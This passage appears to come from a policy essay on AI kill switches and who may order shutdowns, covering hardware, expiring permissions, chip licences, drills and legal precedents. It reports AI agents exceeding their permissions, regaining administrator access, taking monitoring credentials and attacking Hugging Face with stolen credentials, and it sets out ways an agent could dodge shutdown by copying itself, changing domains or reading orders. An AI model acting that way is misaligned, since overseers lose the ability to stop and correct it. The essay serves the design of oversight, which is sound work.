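Enforcement is much easier against a large AI model than against a smart contract, because the model needs specialised hardware. Ethereum limits a smart contract to about 24 kilobytes, and the thousands of computers that store it would be running anyway. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) takes up about 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, roughly 20 million times as much. To run at a useful speed, it has to fit into the memory of specialised chips, which means at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes each. Those chips have an owner, who can be ordered to disconnect them.

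A second weakness of an AI system on rented machines is that it must keep paying rent, so a court can direct an order to a bank or payment company. Tornado Cash needs no money of its own to keep running, because users pay the fee each time they run a smart contract. The agents on sealed chips that hold their own cryptocurrency must also pay rent, although their money may be as hard to freeze as the ether from Binance.

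The reasoning in *Van Loon* would also be much less of an obstacle to sanctions on an AI system. Tornado Cash escaped the sanctions because nobody could exclude anyone from using it. The owner of a server can exclude an AI system by switching the server off, and the server is plainly property. A government that wanted to sanction the model itself, rather than the server, might still face an argument about whether a widely copied file has an owner.

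Most of these advantages disappear with small models. One that fits on an ordinary laptop could spread through hijacked computers as PlugX did, and its operators would pay nothing for the machines. Police could try to delete it under warrants. A large model could in principle be split among many home computers, but the computers would have to exchange data for every word it produced, which would make it very slow and create traffic that internet providers might notice.

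Orders against an AI system could be harder to enforce, mainly because the system might adapt to them. Tornado Cash could not respond to sanctions because it could only process deposits and withdrawals. GameOver Zeus generated its domain names with a fixed formula, so investigators could calculate the future ones and list them in a court order. PlugX deleted itself when it received the right command from the right address, without checking whether the sender was still its operator. An AI agent could choose new domain names, copy itself to another account or stop accepting commands from an address that had started to behave strangely.

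In the botnet cases, the software stayed the same but the people behind it changed their methods, and GameOver Zeus returned in about six weeks. An adaptive AI agent would change its own methods, so the delay might be hours instead of weeks. OpenAI's agents gave some evidence of this in July when they regained administrator access, though they still depended on the company's machines.

For the largest models, the need for hardware probably still matters more than the ability to adapt, because even an inventive system cannot run without chips. But cutting off the hardware works only if the host acts before the system has moved, so secrecy and timing would matter more than they did with Tornado Cash. Prosecutors kept the GameOver Zeus case sealed until the technicians had started work, to avoid warning Bogachev. Against an AI agent, they would also have to keep the order out of any email account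 or file store the agent could read, including those of the company ordered to stop it.

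## How can an off switch be kept out of the system's control?

A prosecutor can keep a court order out of an AI agent's inbox, but somebody still needs a working control to carry out the order. An independent switch is a kill switch that doesn't rely on anything the system can change, including credentials, networks, software and staff instructions. Somebody must also confirm that the system has stopped, using a measurement the system doesn't produce.

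The hospital group described earlier would fail this test, because the head of IT's password, network and dashboard all depend on the agent, and the shared drive that holds her staff's emergency instructions may too. An independent switch could be quite cheap. It might consist of a physical security key in a safe, printed instructions, a telephone line the agent doesn't manage, and an agreement that the cloud company will stop the machines when she calls and confirm from its own records that they have stopped.

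A switch can lose its independence when the system gains new access. In July OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that monitored the company's network, although nobody had given them any. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA therefore tells developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports. It also says that agents should have no access to control tools or logs, according to Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*

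### Permission that runs out

An agent that can't forge a stop command may still be able to block one, for instance by cutting a network connection. Engineers can address this by giving the agent a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. If the agent cuts the connection, the renewal can't arrive and the agent stops.

Roughly speaking, if OpenAI's Control Room service goes down, the machines running the models refuse all requests for output (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). Engineers call this "failing closed".

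The time an agent can keep running after something goes wrong is at most

time to notice + time to decide + remaining life of the permission

OpenAI wants to reduce the last term from 35 seconds to zero, but the time people take to decide can matter far more, as it did in September. Automatic triggers could shorten the first two terms, but they miss a lot. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

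Expiring permissions also stop harmless work whenever the renewal service breaks down. A research laboratory can tolerate these interruptions more easily than a hospital.

### The developer's serving system

OpenAI built its shutdown system, Control Room, into the software that runs its models because its research jobs use many different programs that change often, but all get their output from a few central systems. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company also checks continuously for models running outside Control Room, which the system would not otherwise cover.

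This kind of switch is in daily use, but OpenAI's version is new, and only OpenAI operates it, monitors it and vouches for it. It also covers only OpenAI's models. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model when it loses access to the first. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to stop the system.

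Nguyen is right that one developer's switch is not enough, but his conclusion goes too far. The harness needs a working account with each new provider, which somebody has to pay for. Providers can close those accounts once they know what to look for. To close them in time, they would need a fast and trusted way to warn one another.

People who can't reach the serving system can still try to stop an agent by placing a message telling it to halt in a web page or other material it reads. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tests these "external" kill switches. Anyone who controls some of the agent's input can try one, so Hugging Face could have done so in July. This option is weaker because it works only if the model complies, so the switch isn't independent of the system it is meant to stop. Any hostile website could also easily stop an agent that reliably obeyed such messages.

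### The host's accounts and machines

A hosting company can suspend a customer's account, or let locked-out staff back in, without using the customer's credentials. Hosts routinely suspend customers who don't pay or who break the rules, so the method is well established. Suspension doesn't stop copies on other hosts, and it isn't independent of the AI system if that system runs the host's own control plane.

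Checking that a caller is the customer may take longest, so both sides can agree beforehand who may call, how callers prove their identity and which machines to stop first.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to keep an agent, its supporting infrastructure and the service that runs its model separate where they can, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Staff can then stop one agent by cutting its link to its model while other work on the same machines continues.

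The chipmaker NVIDIA sells a hardware version of this idea called Sentry. It runs on a separate processor beside the one running the agent and sits on the machine's only path to the model, as NVIDIA (2026) explains. Sentry reads the traffic between agent and model, inspects the agent's memory from outside and blocks requests that break the rules. NVIDIA says Sentry can contain an agent within milliseconds, even if the agent has taken over the main machine's software.

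In principle, this fits the design requirement well. But the company using Sentry decides what the rules allow, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* notes that Sentry's value depends on those rules and on whether it recognises bad behaviour. An agent that obtained the credentials for changing the rules could presumably bypass Sentry. Sentry also protects only machines that have the extra processor, so Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* is right to call it a safety net rather than a universal off switch.

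### Power and network connections

Stopping an AI system that runs in a single building "could be trivially easy", Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today, because someone can cut the power or the internet connection. This is the oldest and best-tested kind of off switch, and software can't undo it if the switch is physical and operated by hand.

Shutting off the power is harder in a large data centre. The Indian Express notes that these sites have robust backup systems, so cutting the mains supply may only start the generators, which staff also have to know how to disconnect. If software controls the breakers or door locks, the AI system might gain control of them too, which is a good reason to keep at least one manual switch and an ordinary key.

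Operators can also restrict a system's network access in advance. DIGIT describes four levels in the NCSC's guidance, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model hosted locally. A similar scale for hardware ends with machines that run nothing else. At the strictest level of both scales, shutting the system down disrupts little else, because no other work shares the machines. Few companies would accept that isolation for an agent whose job is to email suppliers or shop online.

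Power use also helps show whether a shutdown worked. A server with eight leading AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load and much less when idle, so a meter that the system can't reach shows whether heavy work has stopped. It can't show which program was running, and a small model on a spare laptop would barely register. Traffic records from a separate router, or from the outside service the agent was using, help with both problems.

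### Controls inside the chips

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should not run without a valid operating licence. A protected part of the chip would check a digital signature from whoever issues the licences. Refusing to renew a licence would stop the chip even if the authorities didn't know where it was, which none of the other switches described here can do.

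Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, Axios reports. Most chips already in use would not be covered, nor would any from a country that did not take part. The chip also can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

If chip licences last 30 days and the issuer simply refuses to renew them, a chip could run for up to 30 more days, or 15 on average if renewals are spread evenly. A one-hour licence would stop it much sooner, but a fault at the issuer that lasted more than an hour would stop every chip in the scheme. Chip licensing therefore seems better suited to a system that people have lost track of than to an emergency that requires a shutdown within minutes.

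### Registering agents

Registration can help a court or victim find out whom to contact about an agent, although it doesn't stop the agent. The operator would register each agent's name, owner and emergency contact. The agent would sign its requests with a digital key, which a website could check against the register. OpenAI took four days to recognise the agents that attacked Hugging Face as its own. Registration might have reduced that to minutes if the agents had used their registered identities.

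They had no reason to, since they were using stolen credentials. Signatures also can't prove that an unsigned visitor is human, so they would not have solved Amazon's difficulty in recognising Comet. Registration will probably work best with companies that want access to banks, shops and government websites and would lose it if they hid.

Public registration is still at an early stage. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in September 2026 that would have NIST develop standards for controlling agents. Josh Gottheimer, one of its supporters in Congress, complained that nobody can see agents or verify who built them.

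A company can keep its own register without waiting for Congress. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends that every agent have a known owner and its own short-lived credentials. He criticises the October guidance for omitting access credentials from its list of layers for developers to monitor. The services that accept those credentials keep logs that the agent doesn't write, so the logs are good evidence of whether it has stopped.

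### Practising the shutdown

An untested off switch may fail when it is needed. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they are doing nothing and can no longer reach its systems. It also recommends testing agents that work together as a group, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

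A drill with a cooperative agent is an easy test, so some drills should use an agent or a human tester trying hard to keep the work going. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance recommends that developers use both people and AI to attack their own controls. It also recommends that shutdown policies cover broken or altered monitors, and that staff check the shutdown mechanism itself before restarting anything.

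The switch has to be part of a larger plan when other people rely on the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says the plan must settle what to stop, who can authorise it, how connected systems will react and what has to continue by independent means. A backup that runs on the same model is not independent, because it will stop at the same moment. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies are at particular risk because many are likely to depend on the same few models.

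The hospital could shut its agent down in stages:

1. Cut the agent's connection to the outside world.
2. Let it read schedules and records but not change them.
3. Move scheduling to staff, or to simpler software that they have practised using.
4. Stop the agent.

The first stage should happen immediately and without warning, because it ends the leak of patients' records and stops the agent from copying itself elsewhere. The later stages can take hours. Slowing the agent down first would be gentler, but it would give a hostile system time to react.

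Monique Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some companies are already asking AI suppliers for the ability to intervene in this way. Governments also need practice. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack, and an off switch would not have provided that information.

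### What Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes

Stock market rules have required something like an independent switch for years. Brokers used to let some customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks, so a faulty trading program could flood the market before the broker noticed. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this by adopting Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers to have controls that reject orders if they exceed pre-set credit limits or if their price or size looks mistaken. With narrow exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the customer whose program is trading can't loosen them.

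The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, lost control of its software. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a program the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new trading orders activated it. The program could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept buying and selling.

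In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and another firm took it over the following year.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them. Once trading began, Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old program on those servers too and made things worse. The firm had no automatic limit to stop its own trading as losses grew, and the SEC fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

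Since 2018, the EU has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, on every exchange it uses, and must know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. A companion regulation requires the exchange to have its own kill function, which it can use if a firm is technically unable to cancel its orders. A firm that has lost access to its own systems can therefore ask the exchange to cancel them.

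Much of this would apply to AI. A company could limit how much an agent may spend, send or delete in an hour, and store those limits where the agent can't edit them. Limits take effect without anyone having to decide in a hurry, and an automatic limit would have saved Knight most of its money. The European rules also suggest that a host should have its own way of stopping a customer's agent ready to use, and that every action should be traceable to one agent and one owner.

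But trading programs are easier to control than AI agents. A stock order has a price and a size, and it has to pass through an exchange that knows the firm. An agent's harmful email may look like all its other emails, and the agent can act through any service it can reach. Trading programs also don't look for ways around their limits, whereas OpenAI's agents did in July. Even in markets, a kill function cancels only the orders still waiting. Knight's losses came from trades it had already completed, most of which the exchanges refused to cancel.

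### Can attackers use the switch?

*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) dismisses as science fiction a scenario in which an AI system attacks the power grid and changes its own servers' passwords to lock people out. Its writers, who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, argue that a mandatory switch would not solve the problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They want regulators to concentrate on testing and secure design.

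A control that can stop a hospital's AI system is also useful to anyone who wants to harm the hospital. Security tools with deep access to other people's machines can do great damage even without an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Outsiders can also gain control of a switch, as a security company did with the PlugX malware's self-delete command when it bought a server address.

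Much of the danger comes from remote control, which designers can avoid by having staff at the company or data centre operate the switch. An official would send them an order, as under the AI Kill Switch Act, and they would confirm through a separate channel that it was genuine. An attacker would have to deceive trained people, which is possible but harder at hundreds of sites at once. Local operation is somewhat slower, so it suits a data centre with staff on duty better than an unattended one.

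Requiring several keys also helps. Suppose that five people hold keys and any three of them can stop the system. If an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

If a switch requires any three of five keys, and each key independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a switch with a single key. If each keyholder has a 90% chance of being reachable in an emergency, at least three will be reachable about 99% of the time. Requiring all five would lower that to 59%. These numbers are only an illustration, and they are much too optimistic if all five people keep their keys in the same password manager.

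A stolen key can do less damage if shutdown powers are graduated. A key that can only cut one agent's internet access is also far less attractive to an attacker than one that stops every customer's service. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* makes a related argument for revoking an agent's access to one system without touching the others. Designers can also limit the switch to stopping things, so that a thief could cause an outage but couldn't read data or give the agent new instructions.

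These replies are convincing for a switch that one company builds for its own systems. Developers such as Anthropic can already shut down their own systems, so the main question is how well they guard that power. The replies are much less convincing for a single national switch or a global chip-licensing key, which would be among the most valuable targets in the world.

### Models that anyone can download

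Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so a developer can be certain of stopping an open-weight model only before publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this reason in July 2025 when he delayed the release of such a model for more safety tests.

After that, people can stop individual copies but not the model as a whole. Most people who use a very large open model, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, rent machines from a host or buy the service from a company, and those firms can shut down their own copies. Chip licences could in theory stop the rest, but they would also stop every other program on the same chips. None of these methods can stop a small model on somebody's laptop.

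Open weights weaken the other switches too, because an agent that loses its commercial model could run on a downloaded one instead. But open weights are also useful in an emergency, as Hugging Face found when it analysed the July attack. A hospital could keep a downloaded model on its own machines as a backup that no outside shutdown would affect.

### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone if a catastrophic AI system had already spread around the world. It finds none of them reliable.

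The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons in space. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground, but it would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A building with metal walls and no windows can weaken the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

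The second option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer considers three ways of doing so:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could withdraw the announcements that tell other networks where to send data. The government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once, and many are foreign.
- **Domain names.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies expired.
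- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned cables, besides satellites and private links.

Shutting down the domain name system looks the most practical, but it could easily hurt people more than it hurts the AI. People need names because they can't remember numerical addresses, but a capable system could store the numbers. Any of these shutdowns would disrupt banking, public safety and industrial control systems, and people would have to coordinate their response without the internet. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, so somebody would still have to remove every copy.

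Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across the internet and use up the computing power it needs, while "hunter/killer" programs would find and delete its copies. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, partly because their makers could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But nobody has built them, and a program strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might also escape control. Digital vermin would ideally have a built-in kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

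## Who should be able to give the order, and who should check them?

Even if no AI system can block an off switch, people still have to decide when to use it, and they may stop a harmless system or leave a dangerous one running. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and what would justify it.

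Who should be able to give the order depends on how much it would shut down and how strong the evidence is. A company can safely let a night-shift engineer cut one agent's internet connection because of a suspicious log entry, but nobody would let the same engineer close a country's data centres on that evidence. People who disagree about who should decide are often imagining shutdowns of very different sizes.

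### Leave it to the developer

Kennedy's bill would require an off switch but leave its use to the company. The company knows its system best, has staff on call, and can act without first explaining the software to an official. No minister could use the switch to punish a company or silence a service.

The main objection to leaving the decision to the developer is that it loses money by stopping, while other people may suffer if it doesn't. It can also misjudge the danger, as OpenAI did in June when it let the test behind the Hugging Face attack continue. Hugging Face had no say in that decision. Even Jack Clark, a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, said in September that society might eventually want rules on mandatory kill switches, according to USA Today.

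A developer should nearly always be free to stop its own system without anyone's permission, but giving only the developer that power is much harder to defend.

### Give the power to the executive

Lieu and Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a shutdown. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports that Lieu wants the federal government to have "clear authority and process" for it. A government can consider harm to everyone, use secret intelligence and contact several companies at once, and its leaders answer to voters. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues.

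An official who decides alone may be mistaken or have an ulterior motive. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint, made after the June shutdown, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least list the incidents that justify an order, but DHS would decide whether an incident had occurred, order the shutdown and rule on the company's first objection.

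### Ask a judge or an independent regulator

A judge has nothing to gain from the outcome, has to give reasons and can hear both sides. Courts can also act faster than Amazon's four-month wait for an injunction suggests, because federal judges can approve urgent search warrants by telephone. But a judge woken at night to order a shutdown knows little about the system and will probably hear only one side's evidence, so judges are better suited to reviewing a shutdown soon afterwards than to starting one.

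An independent regulator could hire engineers and publish its standards in advance. Its independence would depend on whether the president could dismiss its leaders. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up as an independent agency. A regulator might also grow too close to the few companies it supervised.

### Require several bodies to agree

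Requiring agreement makes wrongful shutdowns rarer but also makes it easier to miss a real emergency. Suppose that three bodies each wrongly approve a shutdown in 10% of false alarms and wrongly refuse one in 10% of real emergencies. If they make their mistakes independently, the voting rule has a large effect:

| Who must approve | False alarms that lead to a shutdown | Real emergencies without a shutdown |
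|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The table makes the two-out-of-three rule look like a better compromise than it is, because three bodies that rely on the same briefing will tend to make the same mistake. Agreement also takes time, and under the unanimous rule anyone who wants to keep the system running has to persuade or delay only one body.

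### Create no general power yet

Paul wants Congress to study the risks before it legislates. Thierer goes further in his interview with Reason. He describes the Hugging Face attack as a system doing what it had been directed to do, and thinks the government would be very unlikely to use a kill-switch law in time to stop such an intrusion. He expects companies to do only the legal minimum, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also thinks a mandatory switch over any communications technology would be extremely dangerous if a government abused it.

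The fear of abuse is the most persuasive of these points, because any power Congress creates will pass to later governments, which the bill's supporters may distrust. This fear has made Congress hesitate before. Reason reports that a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" failed partly because people feared it would threaten free speech.

But the government already has other powers. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communications facilities after proclaiming a state or threat of war, and that broad power remained when the 2010 proposal was dropped. Lutnick needed no kill-switch law in June because he used export controls. If Congress does nothing, officials will probably improvise again, with fewer safeguards than a new law could impose. Thierer's criticism is therefore stronger against a broad power than against a narrow one.

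Officials can study the problem without dropping it. On 18 September, Newsom, who vetoed California's first kill-switch bill in 2024, ordered a panel of experts to consider how such a switch might work, according to The Indian Express.

### Dividing the work between five bodies

These positions mostly treat a shutdown as a single decision. A separated chain of command divides it into detecting, deciding, executing, verifying and restarting, and gives each task to a different body. That way, the body that decides on a shutdown can't invent the evidence for it, carry it out itself, declare it a success or keep a company closed indefinitely.

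Suppose that a developer runs an accounting agent for 4,000 companies, and one night the agent starts sending their payment passwords to an unknown server. The chain might work as follows:

| Time | What happens | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | A bank notices strangers using the passwords and calls the developer and a regulator's night desk | Detecting |
| 02:25 | The host's traffic records confirm the leak; the developer's night manager wants to investigate before stopping anything | Detecting |
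| 02:45 | The regulator's duty officer orders a 24-hour block on the agent's payments and outside connections | Deciding |
| 03:05 | The host calls back to check that the order is genuine, then cuts the connections | Executing |
| 04:00 | An outside auditor compares the host's records with the bank's and finds a forgotten group of servers still leaking; the host disconnects them | Verifying |
| 11:00 | A judge hears the regulator and the developer, and lets the agent draft payments but not send them | Restarting, in part |
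| 02:45 the next day | The block ends unless the judge has extended it | Restarting |

If the night manager had held all five powers, he could have stopped the agent by 02:15, 50 minutes sooner. But he wanted to investigate first, and might have waited for his colleagues to arrive at 09:00. On these figures, the separated chain is faster on average if a lone decision-maker would wait until 09:00 more than about one time in eight. OpenAI's slow response to its July alert suggests that such delays can happen. The manager might also have missed the forgotten servers if he had relied on his own dashboard.

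The separated chain compares even better if the developer can still stop the agent without permission. The chain then causes no delay when the developer is willing to act, and matters only when the developer refuses or has lost control.

The timetable is optimistic, however. It assumes that the regulator has staff on duty at night, that the host recognises the regulator's orders and that the auditor already has access to the records. Arranging all this during the emergency could take days.

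Some attacks would be over before the duty officer could answer the telephone. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point to refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. People define those conditions long beforehand. An AI regulator could similarly approve a few automatic triggers, such as an agent creating its own administrator account, and leave less clear cases to the duty officer.

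The 24-hour limit protects the developer only if the official who gave the order can't keep renewing it, so in the accounting example only the judge can extend the block. In May 2025 the US Energy Department used an emergency power to keep a Michigan coal plant open for 90 days beyond its planned retirement, then renewed the order repeatedly. According to *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* (Goldberg, 2026), the D.C. Circuit struck down an order of this kind and on 4 December 2026 refused to reconsider, more than 18 months after the first order.

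### Stopping too soon or too late

Whether the duty officer should wait for a second opinion depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the bank's alarm has a 30% chance of being real. A real leak costs $20 million an hour, and a wrongful shutdown costs $1 million an hour. A second body needs three hours to review the evidence. It never rejects a real alarm and recognises 80% of false ones, but a false alarm it misses keeps the agent off for 24 hours.

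| Arrangement | Expected cost of stopping late | Expected cost of stopping wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official stops the agent, with no review for 24 hours | $0 | $16.8 million | $16.8 million |
| The second body must agree first | $18 million | $3.4 million | $21.4 million |
| One official stops the agent, and the second body reviews it within three hours | $0 | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |

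The $18 million in the second row is 0.3 × 3 hours × $20 million. In the third row, the wrongful cost is

0.7 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 24) × $1 million ≈ $5.0 million

Stopping first and reviewing quickly is by far the cheapest arrangement in this example, because the review ends most wrongful shutdowns within three hours. But the numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If a real leak cost only $1 million an hour, waiting for agreement would be slightly cheaper, at about $4.3 million.

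Later review is also a poor safeguard when a shutdown does irreversible damage. If a patient dies because a hospital system was wrongly shut down, a judge can't undo that by restoring the system hours later. For such shutdowns, it makes sense to require a second approval beforehand, or at least a tested backup.

### How the nuclear regulator does it

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long been able to halt an activity before its order is reviewed. Under its rules, an order can take effect at once if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if a company broke the rules wilfully. The company can demand a hearing and ask the hearing officer to suspend the order's immediate effect on the grounds that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff then have five days to respond, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The agency has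 to show only "adequate evidence" at this stage. After the agency's own review, the company can go to a federal appeals court.

On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission didn't allow the first reactor to restart until April 1989, after the company had changed its management and retrained its staff. Operators keep their own power to shut a reactor down when they think safety requires it, and automatic systems can do so before the operators react.

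The arrangement suits AI quite well in one respect, because it combines a quick order with a published standard and a right to challenge the order. But the NRC licenses every reactor and keeps inspectors at the plants, so it knows what is running and whom to call. No American agency has comparable knowledge of AI systems. A two-year suspension would also be much harsher for an AI developer. Peach Bottom could sell the same electricity in 1989 as in 1987, but a model suspended that long would probably be obsolete.

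### How the government can shut down mobile networks

A less reassuring precedent is Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303), which the US government adopted in 2006 for shutting down mobile networks in an emergency. After the London bombings of July 2005, American authorities had cut mobile service in several New York tunnels, fearing that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. The shutdowns caused confusion, so the government wanted a single process.

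Under SOP 303, a state's homeland security adviser or a DHS official requests a shutdown, which may cover one tunnel or a whole city. A federal coordinating centre checks that the request is genuine, asks questions about whether it is necessary, and notifies the phone companies, which cut the service. When the requesting official decides that the danger has passed, the centre arranges to restore service.

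Different parties therefore make, check and carry out the decision, but the same official can decide both when to stop and when to restart. The procedure doesn't require a judge's approval, and the public doesn't know what questions the centre asks.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, requested the document in 2012. In August 2011, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system had switched off its own mobile equipment in downtown San Francisco stations to disrupt a protest. It hadn't used SOP 303, but the episode showed how an official might misuse such a power. DHS withheld nearly all of the document. A federal judge ordered its release in 2013, but the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in 2015, accepting that disclosure could endanger lives. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2016. The litigation settled whether DHS could keep the procedure secret, but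 no court decided whether a shutdown under it would be lawful.

California responded differently, with a 2013 law that generally requires officials to get a judge's order before they interrupt communications for public safety. In an extreme emergency, they can act first, but they must then apply to a judge within hours.

California's approach is a better model for AI than SOP 303. It is reasonable to keep secret the telephone numbers and passcodes that an impostor might use, but there is much less reason to hide the standard for a shutdown, because a developer can't prepare to meet a standard it hasn't seen.

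### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how well courts can check the government when it issues a security order against a developer that disagrees with it. The order excluded Anthropic from military work and did not shut down its models, but it depended on officials' judgment about risk, as a shutdown order would.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the company's model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act,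 which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the armed forces and the second that it was essential to them.

On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He issued the formal decisions on 3 March, under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court on 9 March.

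In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures before the end of March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The whole official justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, dated three days after Hegseth had announced the result. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The day after the formal decision, he emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

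The D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge under the other statute, reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reported. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

The statutes partly explain the difference. The one at issue in California covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The other covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation. The question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought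 the law covered only subversive or deceptive manipulation.

The courts also disagreed about motive and procedure. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Katsas found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, since it had worked with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy. He also held that a hearing after the exclusion was enough because the government had a legitimate need to move quickly.

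Whichever court was right about the motive, Lin's chronology makes it hard to believe that anyone carefully assessed the risk before the decision. The Pentagon didn't follow its own formal, separated chain of command, which made its intelligence chief responsible for the assessment. A shutdown law should therefore make an order invalid, or at least very brief, unless somebody outside the dispute has assessed the evidence.

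The case also shows that review can come too late. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products had passed before the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's early injunction gave Anthropic more protection in practice against the measures she was reviewing. If an order takes effect immediately, the reviewing court must be able to suspend it within days.

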